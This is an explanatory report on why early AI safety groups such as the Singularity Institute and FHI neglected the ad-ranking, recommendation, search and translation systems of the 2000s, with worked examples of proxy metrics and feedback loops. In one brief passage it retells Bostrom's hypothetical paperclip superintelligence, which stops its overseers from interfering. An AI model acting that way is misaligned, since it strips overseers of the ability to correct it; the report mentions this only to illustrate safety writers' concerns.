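# Why AI Safety Research Paid Little Attention to the Search, Advertising and Recommendation Systems of the 2000s

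## The two groups and the question

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It became an organised field in the 2000s, when a small number of writers began to work out what might happen if somebody built a machine more intelligent than people. In the same decade, search engines, online shops and news sites used software that learned from its users and chose many of the adverts, products and stories that hundreds of millions of people saw. The safety writers paid much less attention to this software than to machines that did not exist, although some of them worked a few miles from the people who built it.

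### The web companies

By 2007 the web systems had reached most people online. Comscore's *61 Billion Searches Conducted Worldwide in August* (2007) reports that 754 million people aged 15 or over searched the web from home or work that month, about 81 times each. They made up 95 per cent of the world's internet audience, according to Search Engine Watch's *Worldwide Internet* (2007). Google's sites, including YouTube, handled 37.1 billion of the 61 billion searches.

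Google told shareholders in its 2007 annual report that it chose every advert it showed through a real-time auction among advertisers. *Predicting Clicks*, a paper by three Microsoft researchers (Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, 2007), explained that most search engines at the time ranked adverts by expected revenue, meaning the chance of a click times the price of a click. The companies therefore needed good estimates of the click-through rate, the share of an item's views that lead to a click.

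A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user out of very many. Amazon's treated one item as related to another if people who bought the first were unusually likely to buy the second, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*. Google had one for news, which tracked the stories a reader looked at and compared them with other people's. The term "web-scale statistical system" covers all software that learns from the recorded behaviour or text of very many web users in order to rank, recommend, price or predict.

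At least some of the people who built these systems thought of them as AI. Richardson and colleagues filed their paper on adverts under "Artificial Intelligence: Learning", and Zhou, Bolelli and colleagues presented *Learning User Clicks in Web Search*, a paper on predicting clicks, at one of the main AI conferences in the same year. Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, had co-written a leading AI textbook. He oversaw about 100 computer scientists, on projects from medical records to machine translation, and told Greene (2007), in *Q&A: Peter Norvig*, that their main allegiance was "to the product they're working on". Google had 16,805 full-time staff at the end of 2007 and drew 99 per cent of its revenue from advertising, according to Search Engine Land's summary of its accounts, *Google 10K*.

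### The safety writers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and over the next three years turned to the problem of making it safe. They meant to build it themselves. In an early 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky listed the steps in order: get tax-exempt status, finish the design to the point where engineers could start, raise money, hire the engineers, and begin.

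The Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an unofficial chronology. On its US tax forms, the Institute first gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 the forms referred to "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". The Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), an announcement from that summer, explained "advanced AI" in brackets as "self-improving cognitive systems". Microsoft's researchers and the AI conferences counted software that ordered adverts by their click-through rate as AI, but the Institute clearly did not have such software in mind.

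The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an academic group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and that closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom was interested in superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds even the most able people in almost every field, but FHI as a whole spent its first years on other things. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, recalls that its first major project, with European Union money, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Members had discussed the risk from AI for years, but it became a core research topic only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. We can infer little from FHI's silence about recommender systems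 in 2007, because it was publishing so little about AI of any kind.

Both organisations were tiny. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director. In February 2011 the Singularity Institute had four full-time employees, on salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, and spent around $500,000 a year in total, which also covered a changing group of fellows. These figures come from the interview notes of Karnofsky (2011). Holden Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and would argue a year later for "tool AI", software that reports options to a person and does not act on its own. The institute's earlier budgets relied on a handful of donors. Three of them gave $323,000 in 2007, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the tax filings. By comparison, Google's search adverts brought in $1.63 billion in the third quarter of 2006, by the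 figure Richardson and colleagues cite, or $323,000 roughly every 26 minutes.

In this report, "early safety writers" means these two organisations and their allied authors from 2000 to 2014. Machine ethics, active from about 2005, was a largely separate research programme to build explicit moral rules or reasoning into machines, though Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute co-wrote two papers on it in 2009.

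The safety writers and the web engineers met at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) estimates that about 600 people came to the one in San Francisco in September 2007. Norvig, Google's director of research, opened the second day. According to a blog post from the conference, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), his talk went from demonstrations of narrow AI to a list of what general AI would need. The 2009 edition of Norvig's textbook with Stuart Russell also mentioned Friendly AI, the Institute's name for AI that is safe and benevolent, and cited Yudkowsky. So the safety writers must have known that Google was doing AI.

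### Basic terms

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected number. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function gives 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that never arrives. If the robot takes the motorway, the parcel has a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 30 per cent chance of being lost, so the expected value is 7. If it takes the back roads, the parcel will certainly be late, so the value is 4. The robot therefore takes the motorway. If the designer had given 8 to a late parcel, the robot would have taken the back roads.

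Ordering adverts by the chance of a click times the price uses the same arithmetic, but the advert system could only put a few adverts in order, while the safety writers imagined an agent free to take any action that raised the number it was maximising. Bostrom's best-known example, which Burden and colleagues (2023) retell in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, is a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips.

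Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves or affects actually want. A program told to empty somebody's inbox could follow the instruction by deleting every message, which the inbox's owner would not have wanted. MIRI says the term came into use more than a decade after the Institute took up the problem, so a search of texts from 2005 for "alignment" will miss most of what the early safety writers wrote about it.

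Narrow AI does one kind of task. For example, a program that predicts clicks on adverts cannot plan a holiday or repair a bicycle. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do both, along with most other tasks a person can do.

The other three terms describe trouble that can arise in a system of either kind, and the web companies supply easy examples.

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users want. Norvig told Greene that Google tracked clicks, and that if a user clicked the first result and was then done, that "probably means they got what they wanted". But a user who clicked the first result and then gave up would leave much the same record. Google therefore also paid people to judge the results of randomly chosen queries. Norvig called their opinions "more of a gold standard" but said that the company could not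 afford as many of them. Systems usually rely on proxies for this reason, because the better measure is more expensive.

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the behaviour it later learns from. Clicks on adverts fall sharply further down the page, by as much as 90 per cent. An advert that starts at the top will collect clicks because of its position, and a system that treats those clicks as a sign of quality will keep it there. The people who make web pages also respond to rankings. When Norvig was asked at the 2007 Summit what had surprised Google about the web, he answered, "We were all surprised at how game theoretic it is" (Farber, 2007, *Google co-evolving with the Web*).

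Distribution shift occurs when a learned model is given inputs unlike those it was trained on. Richardson and colleagues trained their model on adverts from ordinary self-service accounts and left out those from professionally managed accounts, partly because the managed adverts had a different average click-through rate and varied less. They advised modelling the managed adverts separately. Anyone who had used the original model on them would have had no reason to trust its estimates.

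### Gap, cause and error

Testing whether the early safety writers paid little attention to web systems requires a definition of attention. A text analysing how a ranking or recommender system behaves would count, as would a talk on the subject, a staff member assigned to study it, a grant for such work, or an experiment on a running system. A passing mention of Google counts for much less. Karnofsky's notes list what people at the Institute were working on in February 2011. Yudkowsky was turning a collection of online essays on rationality into two books. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, was planning an expert panel to sort out the literature on topics such as diet. Others were trying to get papers into academic venues, including an AGI conference described in the notes as Google's, and the fellows were modelling friendliness and thinking about why we see no signs of other civilisations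 in space. Nobody on the list was studying a deployed web system, but this is one list from one month, and a fair test needs many more.

An organisation with four employees will have ignored nearly everything, so it makes sense to compare the share of its output that went to web systems with the share that went to hypothetical agents. Readers can estimate both shares, at least roughly, from papers and conference programmes, and so judge whether there was a gap.

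The cause of this lack of attention is harder to establish. The writers gave some reasons themselves, but these may be incomplete or flattering to them. In the same interview, Karnofsky suggested that if the Institute had real insight into AGI, it should be able to produce something useful in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation. The Institute's representatives disagreed. They thought that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous and work against their mission. That is a reason to avoid making practical products, but hardly a reason to avoid studying other people's.

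Whether the gap was an error depends on what closer study would have achieved. The small group of AI safety writers gave up something valuable if studying web systems would have helped them understand the agents they feared, or if those systems were doing serious harm that nobody else was examining. But their choice looks like a reasonable division of labour if other fields were already studying the subject well, or if the lessons do not carry over to far more capable machines. The answer also depends on what anyone could have known in 2007, which is less than is obvious now.

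It is too simple to say that the early safety writers were used to rule-based programs and so failed to recognise statistics as AI. That explanation assumes that they worked on symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules and symbols written by hand, and that the web systems were mostly learned.

The first assumption looks doubtful. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) proposed to formalise general intelligence using probability theory and algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Burden and colleagues likewise describe the safety work of the 2000s as a turn towards decision theory and Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. This work was theoretical and very different from fitting a model to a log of clicks, but it was not rule-writing either.

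The assumption about the web systems also needs qualifying. Richardson and colleagues explain that for an advert with plenty of views, the estimated click-through rate was just its clicks divided by its views. Their trained model was for new adverts, which had no click history. When they wrote the paper, Yahoo, second to Google in number of searches, still ranked adverts by the advertiser's bid alone, though it planned to switch soon to ranking by expected revenue.

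## How search, advertising and recommendation systems worked in the 2000s

Web engineers in the 2000s usually wrote the formula that determined the final result, picked its inputs and decided what counted as success. The software then estimated some of the numbers in the formula from records of what people had done or written. How much of a system was learned from data varied a lot. Little of Google's search ranking was learned for most of the decade, while Google's translation system learned almost everything it used.

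### Adverts

An advertiser on a search engine chose keywords and set a bid, the most it would pay for a click. When a user typed a query, the engine collected the adverts whose keywords matched and ran an auction for the few places on the page. *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) describes the expected-revenue rule, which scores an advert by multiplying its bid by the probability that the user would click it in the top position.

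Suppose advert A has a bid of $2.00 a click and a click-through rate of 1 per cent, while advert B has a bid of $0.50 and a rate of 6 per cent. Multiplying bid by rate gives A a score of 2 cents a showing and B a score of 3 cents, so B goes first, although its bid is only a quarter of A's.

B does not pay its own bid. It pays the lowest price per click that would still have kept it ahead of A:

price per click = (next advert's bid × next advert's click-through rate) ÷ own click-through rate

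For B this comes to $2.00 × 0.01 ÷ 0.06, or about $0.33. If B lowers its bid from $0.50 to $0.45, it keeps its place and pays the same price, so it has less reason to keep adjusting its bid.

A mistaken prediction can change both the winner and the price. If the engine had predicted a click rate of 3 per cent for B, B's score would have been 1.5 cents. A would have won the top position and paid $1.50 a click, although users were one-sixth as likely to click A's advert as B's.

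Predictions can rank the adverts correctly by click rate and still produce the wrong winner. If the engine overestimated both rates by one percentage point, making them 2 and 7 per cent, B would still have the higher predicted rate, but A would score 4 cents to B's 3.5 and win. The predictions therefore had to be calibrated. Quiñonero Candela (2010) summed this up on a slide about Bing's system as "2% prediction means 2% clicks".

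An advert had to be shown many times before its click record became a reliable guide to its true click rate. Richardson and colleagues calculated that an advert with a true click rate of 5 per cent must be shown 1,000 times before there is even an 85 per cent chance that the estimate is within one percentage point of the true rate. Many advertisers started new campaigns every month, and some every day, so the search engine always had a large stock of adverts with no click record.

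For these, the Microsoft team used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about an advert and turns the total into a probability:

click-through rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Z)), where Z = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature, a fact written as a number, such as the number of words in the title, or 1 if the word "official" appears and 0 if it does not. Each w is a weight that the computer learns from past clicks. For example, an advert with a total of −4 gets a predicted rate of 1.8 per cent. If "official" has a weight of 0.5, adding the word raises the prediction to 2.9 per cent. If "deals" has a weight of −0.5, adding it instead lowers the prediction to 1.1 per cent. I made up these weights, but in the trained model "official" did have one of the highest and "deals" one of the lowest.

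People still had to choose the features. The team designed 81 by hand to capture the quality of an advert. Some counted exclamation marks, and others recorded whether the web address ended in .com or whether the page behind the advert was covered in adverts. The team also added a feature for each of the 10,000 most common words, and several for how other adverts with the same or similar keywords had done. They trained the model on 70 per cent of the advertisers and tested it on advertisers left out of the training data.

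The full model cut the prediction error by about 29 per cent compared with always guessing the average rate. To the team's surprise, the list of common words accounted for roughly three-quarters of the gain from the advert-quality features, and the 81 handmade features for the rest. A more flexible method, boosted regression trees, did no better than logistic regression.

Once a new advert began to collect clicks, the engine could combine the model's prediction with the advert's actual click rate. Richardson and colleagues used a standard formula that treats the prediction as the result of a number of imaginary showings. If the model predicts a click rate of 2 per cent and the engineers give this the weight of 100 showings, the advert starts with 2 imaginary clicks. After 100 real showings and 6 real clicks, the estimate is 8 clicks out of 200, or 4 per cent. The model's prediction was useful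 for up to about 100 real showings.

Bing's managers held a company-wide competition for the best click predictor. Graepel and colleagues' system tied for first place, won the next competition and replaced Bing's earlier predictor in the summer of 2009. It also adds up weighted features, but it is Bayesian, so it stores an estimate of each weight and how uncertain that estimate is. A click can therefore change the weight of a rare keyword a lot, but it barely changes the weight of a feature that has appeared millions of times.

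Google was still using logistic regression a few years later, on a much larger scale. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes a model with billions of weights that made many billions of predictions a day. Each time an ad was shown, the model compared its predicted probability of a click with the outcome, which was 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and adjusted the weights involved in proportion to the difference. If it had predicted 3 per cent, a click raised those weights in proportion to 0.97, and no click lowered them in proportion to 0.03. When the true rate is 3 per cent, the rare large increases and frequent small decreases cancel out, so the weights settle. Because the model had a single layer, unlike a deep neural network, Google could train it on more data.

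An engine that chooses adverts this way maximises expected value, as the delivery robot does when it chooses a road. Its possible actions are the adverts it could show, and the value of a click is the bid. Bing's advert server therefore used the same decision rule as the agents in the safety writers' arguments, and it was a working example of a utility maximiser in everyday public use.

However, the learned part of the advert system only made predictions. Its training rewarded accurate predictions equally, whether or not anyone clicked. The maximising took place in the auction rule, which people had written and could change. They did adjust it. Graepel and colleagues mention minimum prices and extra criteria in the score, such as the relevance of the page the advert linked to.

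The auction rule also had a very short horizon (the stretch of the future that a system takes into account when it chooses). It covered only one showing at a time. If a misleading advert made users trust adverts less the following month, the rule did not factor in that loss of trust.

The engineers knew that a short horizon caused problems. The engine learned only from adverts it had shown, so if it always showed the ones with the best predictions, it would never collect the data to reveal that some of the others were better. Graepel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Their model partly addressed the problem by tracking the uncertainty in its predictions, so the engine could sometimes show an advert whose click rate was still uncertain.

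Engineers at the two companies described the incentives in search advertising differently. In the slides for their 2013 talk, McMahan and colleagues argued that search adverts "align incentives", because the search engine gets paid only if the user clicks. Graepel and colleagues wrote that advertisers, users and the search engine have different and even contradictory objectives: a return on their money for advertisers, relevant adverts for users, and revenue and growth for the engine. The second account seems more accurate to me. Payment per click discourages search companies from showing adverts that nobody wants to look at, but they also get paid when a user clicks an advert and regrets it.

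### Recommendations

Amazon's recommendations did not maximise anything so explicit. Linden, Smith and York described the method, which they called item-to-item collaborative filtering, in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, an article from early 2003. For each item, the program finds everyone who bought it and counts how many of them bought each other item. It then calculates how similar each pair of items is. A common measure is the cosine, which for simple purchase records is the number of people who bought both items, divided by the square root of the product of the two items' buyer counts.

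Suppose that 100 people bought a book on beekeeping, 400 bought a protective suit and 60 bought both. The similarity between the book and the suit is 60 ÷ √(100 × 400), or 0.3. Another 10,000 people bought a bestselling novel, including 80 of those who bought the beekeeping book. The novel shares more buyers with the book than the suit does, but its similarity is only 80 ÷ √(100 × 10,000), or 0.08, so the program recommends the suit.

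Amazon did this slow calculation in advance and stored the results in a table. When a customer arrived, the site looked up the products most similar to those the customer had bought or rated, and combined the lists. Older methods searched for similar customers instead, which took too long for a shop with more than 29 million customers and several million products. One data set researchers had used to test such methods covered 35,000 customers and 3,000 items.

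The learned part of Amazon's recommendation system was a table of which products people bought together. It did not estimate how a customer would respond to a recommendation. Amazon's staff judged the results by the share of people who clicked and bought. Linden and colleagues wrote that these rates "vastly exceed" those of banner adverts and bestseller lists, but gave no figures.

In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, promised a million dollars to the first outside team to predict customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. Contestants received about 100 million past ratings, each from one to five stars, and had to predict others that Netflix had held back.

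Netflix scored entries in the Netflix Prize by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and real ratings. If a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars and the customer gives 5, 3 and 3, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2, the squares average 1.67 and the error is about 1.29. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. A team that combined many models won in 2009.

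This measure was easy to check, but it did not closely match what a recommender system needs to do. An error on a film the customer hated counted as much as an error on a favourite, although only the top few films appear as recommendations. The test also covered only films that people had chosen to rate.

YouTube had weaker evidence of its users' tastes than Amazon or Netflix, because a click on a three-minute video may reveal much less than buying a book or renting a film. Linden (2011), in *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, summarised a 2010 paper by eleven Google employees about YouTube's recommendation system. They had replaced an earlier method based on random walks with one that started from the videos a user had watched or liked and found others that people tended to watch as well. The system then ranked these by quality and by the user's tastes, and filtered them for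 variety. Recommendations produced about 60 per cent of video clicks from the home page, and the new method performed at 207 per cent of the level of a list of the most viewed videos.

Linden saw this as a victory for Amazon's algorithm over a decade of newer research, including the work on the Netflix Prize, though as the algorithm's designer he was not a neutral judge. One reader replied that YouTube used a different formula for similarity. Linden thought the core was the same, with a small change to the formula and a larger layer of reordering on top.

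The Google employees listed measures of success including click-through rate, clicks that led to substantial watching, and session length. But according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team put views above everything else when Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011. Its engineers set the learning system to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but users often switched videos instead of finishing long ones. Both accounts can be true, because a company can track how long people watch and still rank videos by the chance of a click.

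In 2012 YouTube changed the objective from attracting clicks to increasing the time viewers spent watching, first for suggested videos and then for search. It told video makers that the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. When it announced the change to search, YouTube said that viewers in its experiments had clicked less and watched more.

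Watch time was still a proxy metric, since people can spend an evening on videos they do not value. It also gave the system a longer horizon, because what people did after clicking a suggestion now counted too. Most research on whether such systems also change what people like came after 2016.

### Search results

PageRank, the algorithm that made Google famous, scores a web page by the links that point to it, and a link from a high-scoring page counts for more. A page's score is the share of time that a person would spend on it if they followed links at random forever and occasionally jumped to a random page. The calculation is statistical, because it draws on the choices of everybody who has ever put a link on a web page. But it does not learn from searchers, has no training examples and does not predict anything.

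By 2007 Google was ranking pages by combining PageRank with around 200 other signals, such as whether the words of the query appeared in a page's title. Engineers adjusted the weights of these signals by hand and tested the changes. Some parts of search outside the ranking did learn from data. For instance, Google Research's 2006 post *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* lists spelling correction among the uses of the group's statistical models of text.

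Google's rivals started using machine learning to set the weights earlier than Google did. Microsoft researchers published a method called RankNet in 2005, and Microsoft's search engine soon used it. RankNet learns from pairs of pages that human judges have graded for the same query. It scores each page, then converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that the first page should rank above the second, using the same curve that Richardson and colleagues used for adverts. Training adjusts the weights until the page with the better grade usually scores higher. Yahoo also used machine learning to rank pages.

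Google had human judges too, as Norvig had told Greene, so it probably had enough training data. In 2008 Norvig still said that engineers set the final formula, partly because they feared that a learned one would fail badly on unusual queries. Google did not announce RankBrain, a learned component of its main ranking, until 2015.

Search was the web product that everybody knew, but at the largest search company people chose the ranking weights. An outsider at the time who wanted to study a system that had learned its weights would have had to look at the adverts beside the results, and the companies described those advertising systems mainly in technical papers.

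### Translation

Google's translation system used very few handwritten rules. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in a patent application, explain the principle. To translate a French sentence f, the system looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor, from a language model, is the probability that somebody would write e in English. The second, from a translation model, is the probability that e would be translated into French as f. Given "la maison blanche", a translation model might assign about the same probability to "the white house" and "the house white", since both contain the right words. The language model would assign a much higher probability to "the white house".

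The translation model learned from texts that people had translated, such as the proceedings of the United Nations, which exist in six languages. The language model learned by counting how often words appeared together. To estimate the chance that "wheelbarrow" follows "red", it divided the number of times "red wheelbarrow" appeared in its text by the number of times "red" appeared. It could do the same with longer sequences, called n-grams, and multiply the probabilities to score a whole sentence.

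Most long word sequences never appear even in an enormous collection of text, and a count of zero would give any sentence containing one a score of zero. The Google team's method, called Stupid Backoff, dropped the first word of a missing sequence, looked up the shorter sequence and multiplied its frequency by a penalty. If "rusty red wheelbarrow" was missing, for example, the system used a reduced score for "red wheelbarrow". These scores did not add up to 1, as probabilities must, but skipping that requirement made it much easier to spread the work over many machines.

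*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes language models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens (words, punctuation marks and sentence boundaries) and containing up to 300 billion n-grams. In 2007, a "large language model" was a huge table of counts, not a neural network. A year earlier, Google Research had written that such models were usually trained on a few billion words at most, and that "there's no data like more data".

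*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a March 2009 essay by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, turned this experience into general advice. It concluded that a simple model with plenty of data invariably beat a more elaborate one with less. Early translation programs had relied on elaborate rules of grammar and meaning, but by 2009 the successful ones consisted mostly of memorised phrases. Engineers added a general rule only where it worked better than memorising, as it did for dates and numbers. The essay gave a similar example from photography, a program that filled holes in pictures with pieces of other pictures. The program worked poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

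They also explained that this worked better for tasks such as translation, which people do every day for their own reasons, so the examples already exist. Nobody routinely marks the parts of speech in a newspaper, so researchers had to pay experts to do it. The advice to collect more data therefore best suited tasks that leave a record on the web. Advertising was one of these tasks, and its results fit the advice, since a plain list of words contributed more than the features the researchers had thought up.

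Halevy and colleagues suggested that engineers should stop acting as if their goal were to write "extremely elegant theories". The Singularity Institute was looking for an elegant theory of general intelligence, and a table of 300 billion n-grams would have seemed unlikely to lead to one.

### Objectives and horizons

The table below gives the horizon each system used in its own calculations, but the staff who ran these systems could look further ahead. YouTube's engineers, for example, compared new versions on live traffic using measures such as session length. A company that keeps whichever version scores best can end up with a product that affects people over hours or weeks, even if no program in it plans beyond the next click.

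| System | Learned part | Objective | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search adverts at Bing and Google | Probability of a click | Highest bid × predicted click-through rate | One showing |
| Amazon recommendations | Table of similar products | None explicit; staff tracked clicks and purchases | None |
| Netflix Prize entries | Predicted star ratings | Lowest root-mean-square error | One rating |
| YouTube recommendations in 2011 | Which videos a user is likely to click | Most clicks | The next click |
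| YouTube recommendations from 2012 | Which videos keep a user watching | Most watch time | Beyond the click, into the viewing that follows |
| Google search ranking in the 2000s | Some supporting parts, such as spelling correction | Relevance, through weights set by hand | One query |
| Microsoft search ranking from 2005 | Weights of the signals | Agreement with human judges | One query |
| Google translation | Phrase tables and n-gram counts | Most probable translation | One sentence |

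## Failures that engineers recorded in their own systems

Engineers at Google and Microsoft ran into several of the problems that alignment researchers now study, though they seldom described these problems as dangers. A search engine that gave bad results would eventually lose users and money, so its engineers had good reason to find the causes, and some published what they found.

### Unfamiliar queries

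In May 2008 Anand Rajaraman, who taught computer science at Stanford and had co-founded the search company Kosmix, wrote a blog post about a conversation with Norvig. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008), a post on Linden's blog, quotes the main passage. Google had trained a model to combine its roughly 200 ranking signals. By Google's own quality measures, the model was as good as the engineers' handmade formula and sometimes better.

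Norvig suggested two reasons why Google still used the handmade formula. One was hubris, since the experts who created the formula believed they could do better than a machine. The other was that the search team feared "catastrophic errors" on searches very unlike those in the training data, and thought the handmade formula was less likely to make them.

A high average score does not rule out such errors. Suppose the handmade formula scores 70 out of 100 on every query, while the learned one scores 71 on 999 of 1,000 queries and fails completely on the other, scoring 0. The learned formula still has the higher average, 70.9. If the test queries resemble the training queries, the test may not reveal the failure.

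Rajaraman asked whether anyone could trust such models to fly planes or drive cars if Google would not trust them to rank web pages. The data-mining newsletter KDnuggets turned his question into a reader poll, *New Poll* (2008), on whether machine learning algorithms could ever be fully trusted with real-world problems.

The post is one man's account of a conversation, and Norvig had moved from directing search quality to directing research about three years earlier. But later statements from Google are consistent with it. Amit Singhal, who led Google's search team, hesitated to use more machine learning because it could be unpredictable and opaque, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* In 2023 Pandu Nayak, another senior figure in Google search, testified in court that turning everything over to deep learning would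 be "risky" because the result would be very hard to control. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* summarises the testimony.

The engineer Hyung-Jin Kim gave a slightly different reason in the Department of Justice's notes, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). He said that engineers still crafted almost every ranking signal by hand so that Google would know what to fix if anything broke. People have a better chance of repairing a formula they can read, even though it may fail as often as a learned one. Kim also explained that Google ran a regression on data such as clicks and human ratings for most signals, so the "hand-crafted" ranking contained plenty of statistics, in pieces small enough for an engineer to inspect.

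By 2016 Google had found that RankBrain scored 10 per cent higher than the company's own engineers at ranking pages in its evaluations.

*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper, describes a system for finding a model's rare failures. It paid people for examples the model would get wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. They found more errors than the usual methods did, and many more in which the model was confident. AI companies now do something similar, called red-teaming.

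### Metrics that rose as results got worse

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and clicked on more adverts because the adverts now compared well with the results. Bing's executives judged the search engine's progress by its share of all searches and by its revenue, so by their measures the bug looked like a large improvement.

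To see why the numbers misled, the team broke down the number of queries:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The full formula also multiplies by the number of users, but an experiment fixes that number when it divides people into groups.

Suppose users normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20. If bad results increase queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. Some users may then tire of Bing. If the average falls to 8 sessions a month, the total drops to 17.6, but the experiment may be over by then.

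Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user the key measure in Bing's experiments, since satisfied users come back more often. They wanted queries per session to fall, but only if users were completing their tasks, because users who give up also make fewer queries. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a later textbook, that Bing still counted revenue but weighed it against measures of users' experience, because revenue alone could reward filling the site with adverts.

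Sessions per user is a better proxy but still an imperfect one, because people may return to a search engine out of habit or because it came with their computer.

Microsoft published this analysis in 2012, and seven years later Google's search managers were arguing about the same metric. The emails in *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019) concern a company goal of raising commercial queries by 2 per cent that year. Shashi Thakur pointed out that helping people finish their searches efficiently could reduce the number of queries, at least in the short term. Ben Gomes, who helped lead search, agreed that the team was "getting too close to the money".

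In a draft email, Gomes warned that trying to increase the number of queries could in theory reward Google for switching off its spelling correction. He never sent the email, and later testified that he did not think Google would do this, according to Gizmodo's *New Google trial docs explain why search is worse*. He and Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, agreed to count groups of queries instead of individual ones. Google's managers understood the problem with the metric, but they were under pressure to meet revenue targets.

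Clicks on search results also have weaknesses. SEO Book's *Google Does Not Directly Use Search Usage Data in Relevancy Algorithms* quotes Rajaraman's second post about Norvig's account. When Google tried new ranking formulas, its data on users' behaviour never changed much. One explanation was that people clicked the first result no matter what, and another was that they did not know what they were missing. If the best page about diabetes in pregnancy is on the fourth page of results, hardly anybody will click it, and the logs will not show that users missed it.

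Even when users click, their clicks are hard to interpret. Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), a set of slides from 2020, gives the example of a user who clicks three results. All three were probably bad, because the user kept looking. Google's staff had worked for more than 15 years on inferring the quality of results from such behaviour.

Engineers kept using click data because there was so much of it. *Unified Click Prediction* (Lehman, 2016), an internal Google presentation, compares about a million human ratings with about 100 billion clicks. The clicks showed, for instance, that pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title ranked too low for searches beginning with "dr". Google's set of 15,000 rated queries contained a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million.

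Lehman called clicks a "proxy objective" and wrote that if Google simply showed people what they wanted to click, it would promote clickbait and pornography, demote official pages, and favour appealing results that had little to do with the query. He still recommended predicting clicks, boosting the results that people were likely to click, and then patching the problems. He described this approach as "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it," and wrote that Google had used it for years.

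Ten years earlier, the recommender-system researchers Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan had made a related complaint. In *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* (2006), they argued that accuracy metrics had hurt their field. The usual test, which Netflix also chose for its prize that year, scored programs on how well they predicted ratings that people had already given. A travel recommender could do well by listing places a person had already visited, which is little help in planning a holiday. They wanted researchers to judge whole lists of recommendations and to ask whether people found them useful.

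### Feedback loops

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) described three feedback loops in Bing's advertising. The adverts on a page affect whether users come back to the site. The adverts also affect advertisers' profits, and so their later bids. The third loop arises because the adverts shown determine which clicks the system can record and learn from. Auction theory explained the advertisers' reactions, and research on exploration and exploitation explained the effect on training data, but no theory covered everything that happened in a real system.

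Past clicks could mislead engineers even about a single page. The team examined 4,000 results pages to see whether a top advert with a high predicted click rate raised or lowered clicks on the advert below it. The table gives the share of pages on which users clicked the second advert.

| Predicted click rate of the second advert | Below a weak top advert | Below a strong top advert |
|---|---|---|
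| Low | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| High | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| All pages | 6.2% | 7.5% |

A strong top advert seems to help the second one across all pages but hurt it within each group of pages. This is probably because people who want to buy something click more on every advert, so strong top adverts and clicks on second adverts tend to occur on the same pages.

If that is right, a more accurate model could lose Bing money. A model that accounted for competition from the top advert would lower its predictions for second adverts on pages where people wanted to buy. Some of those adverts would then move to the side of the page, where fewer people would notice them.

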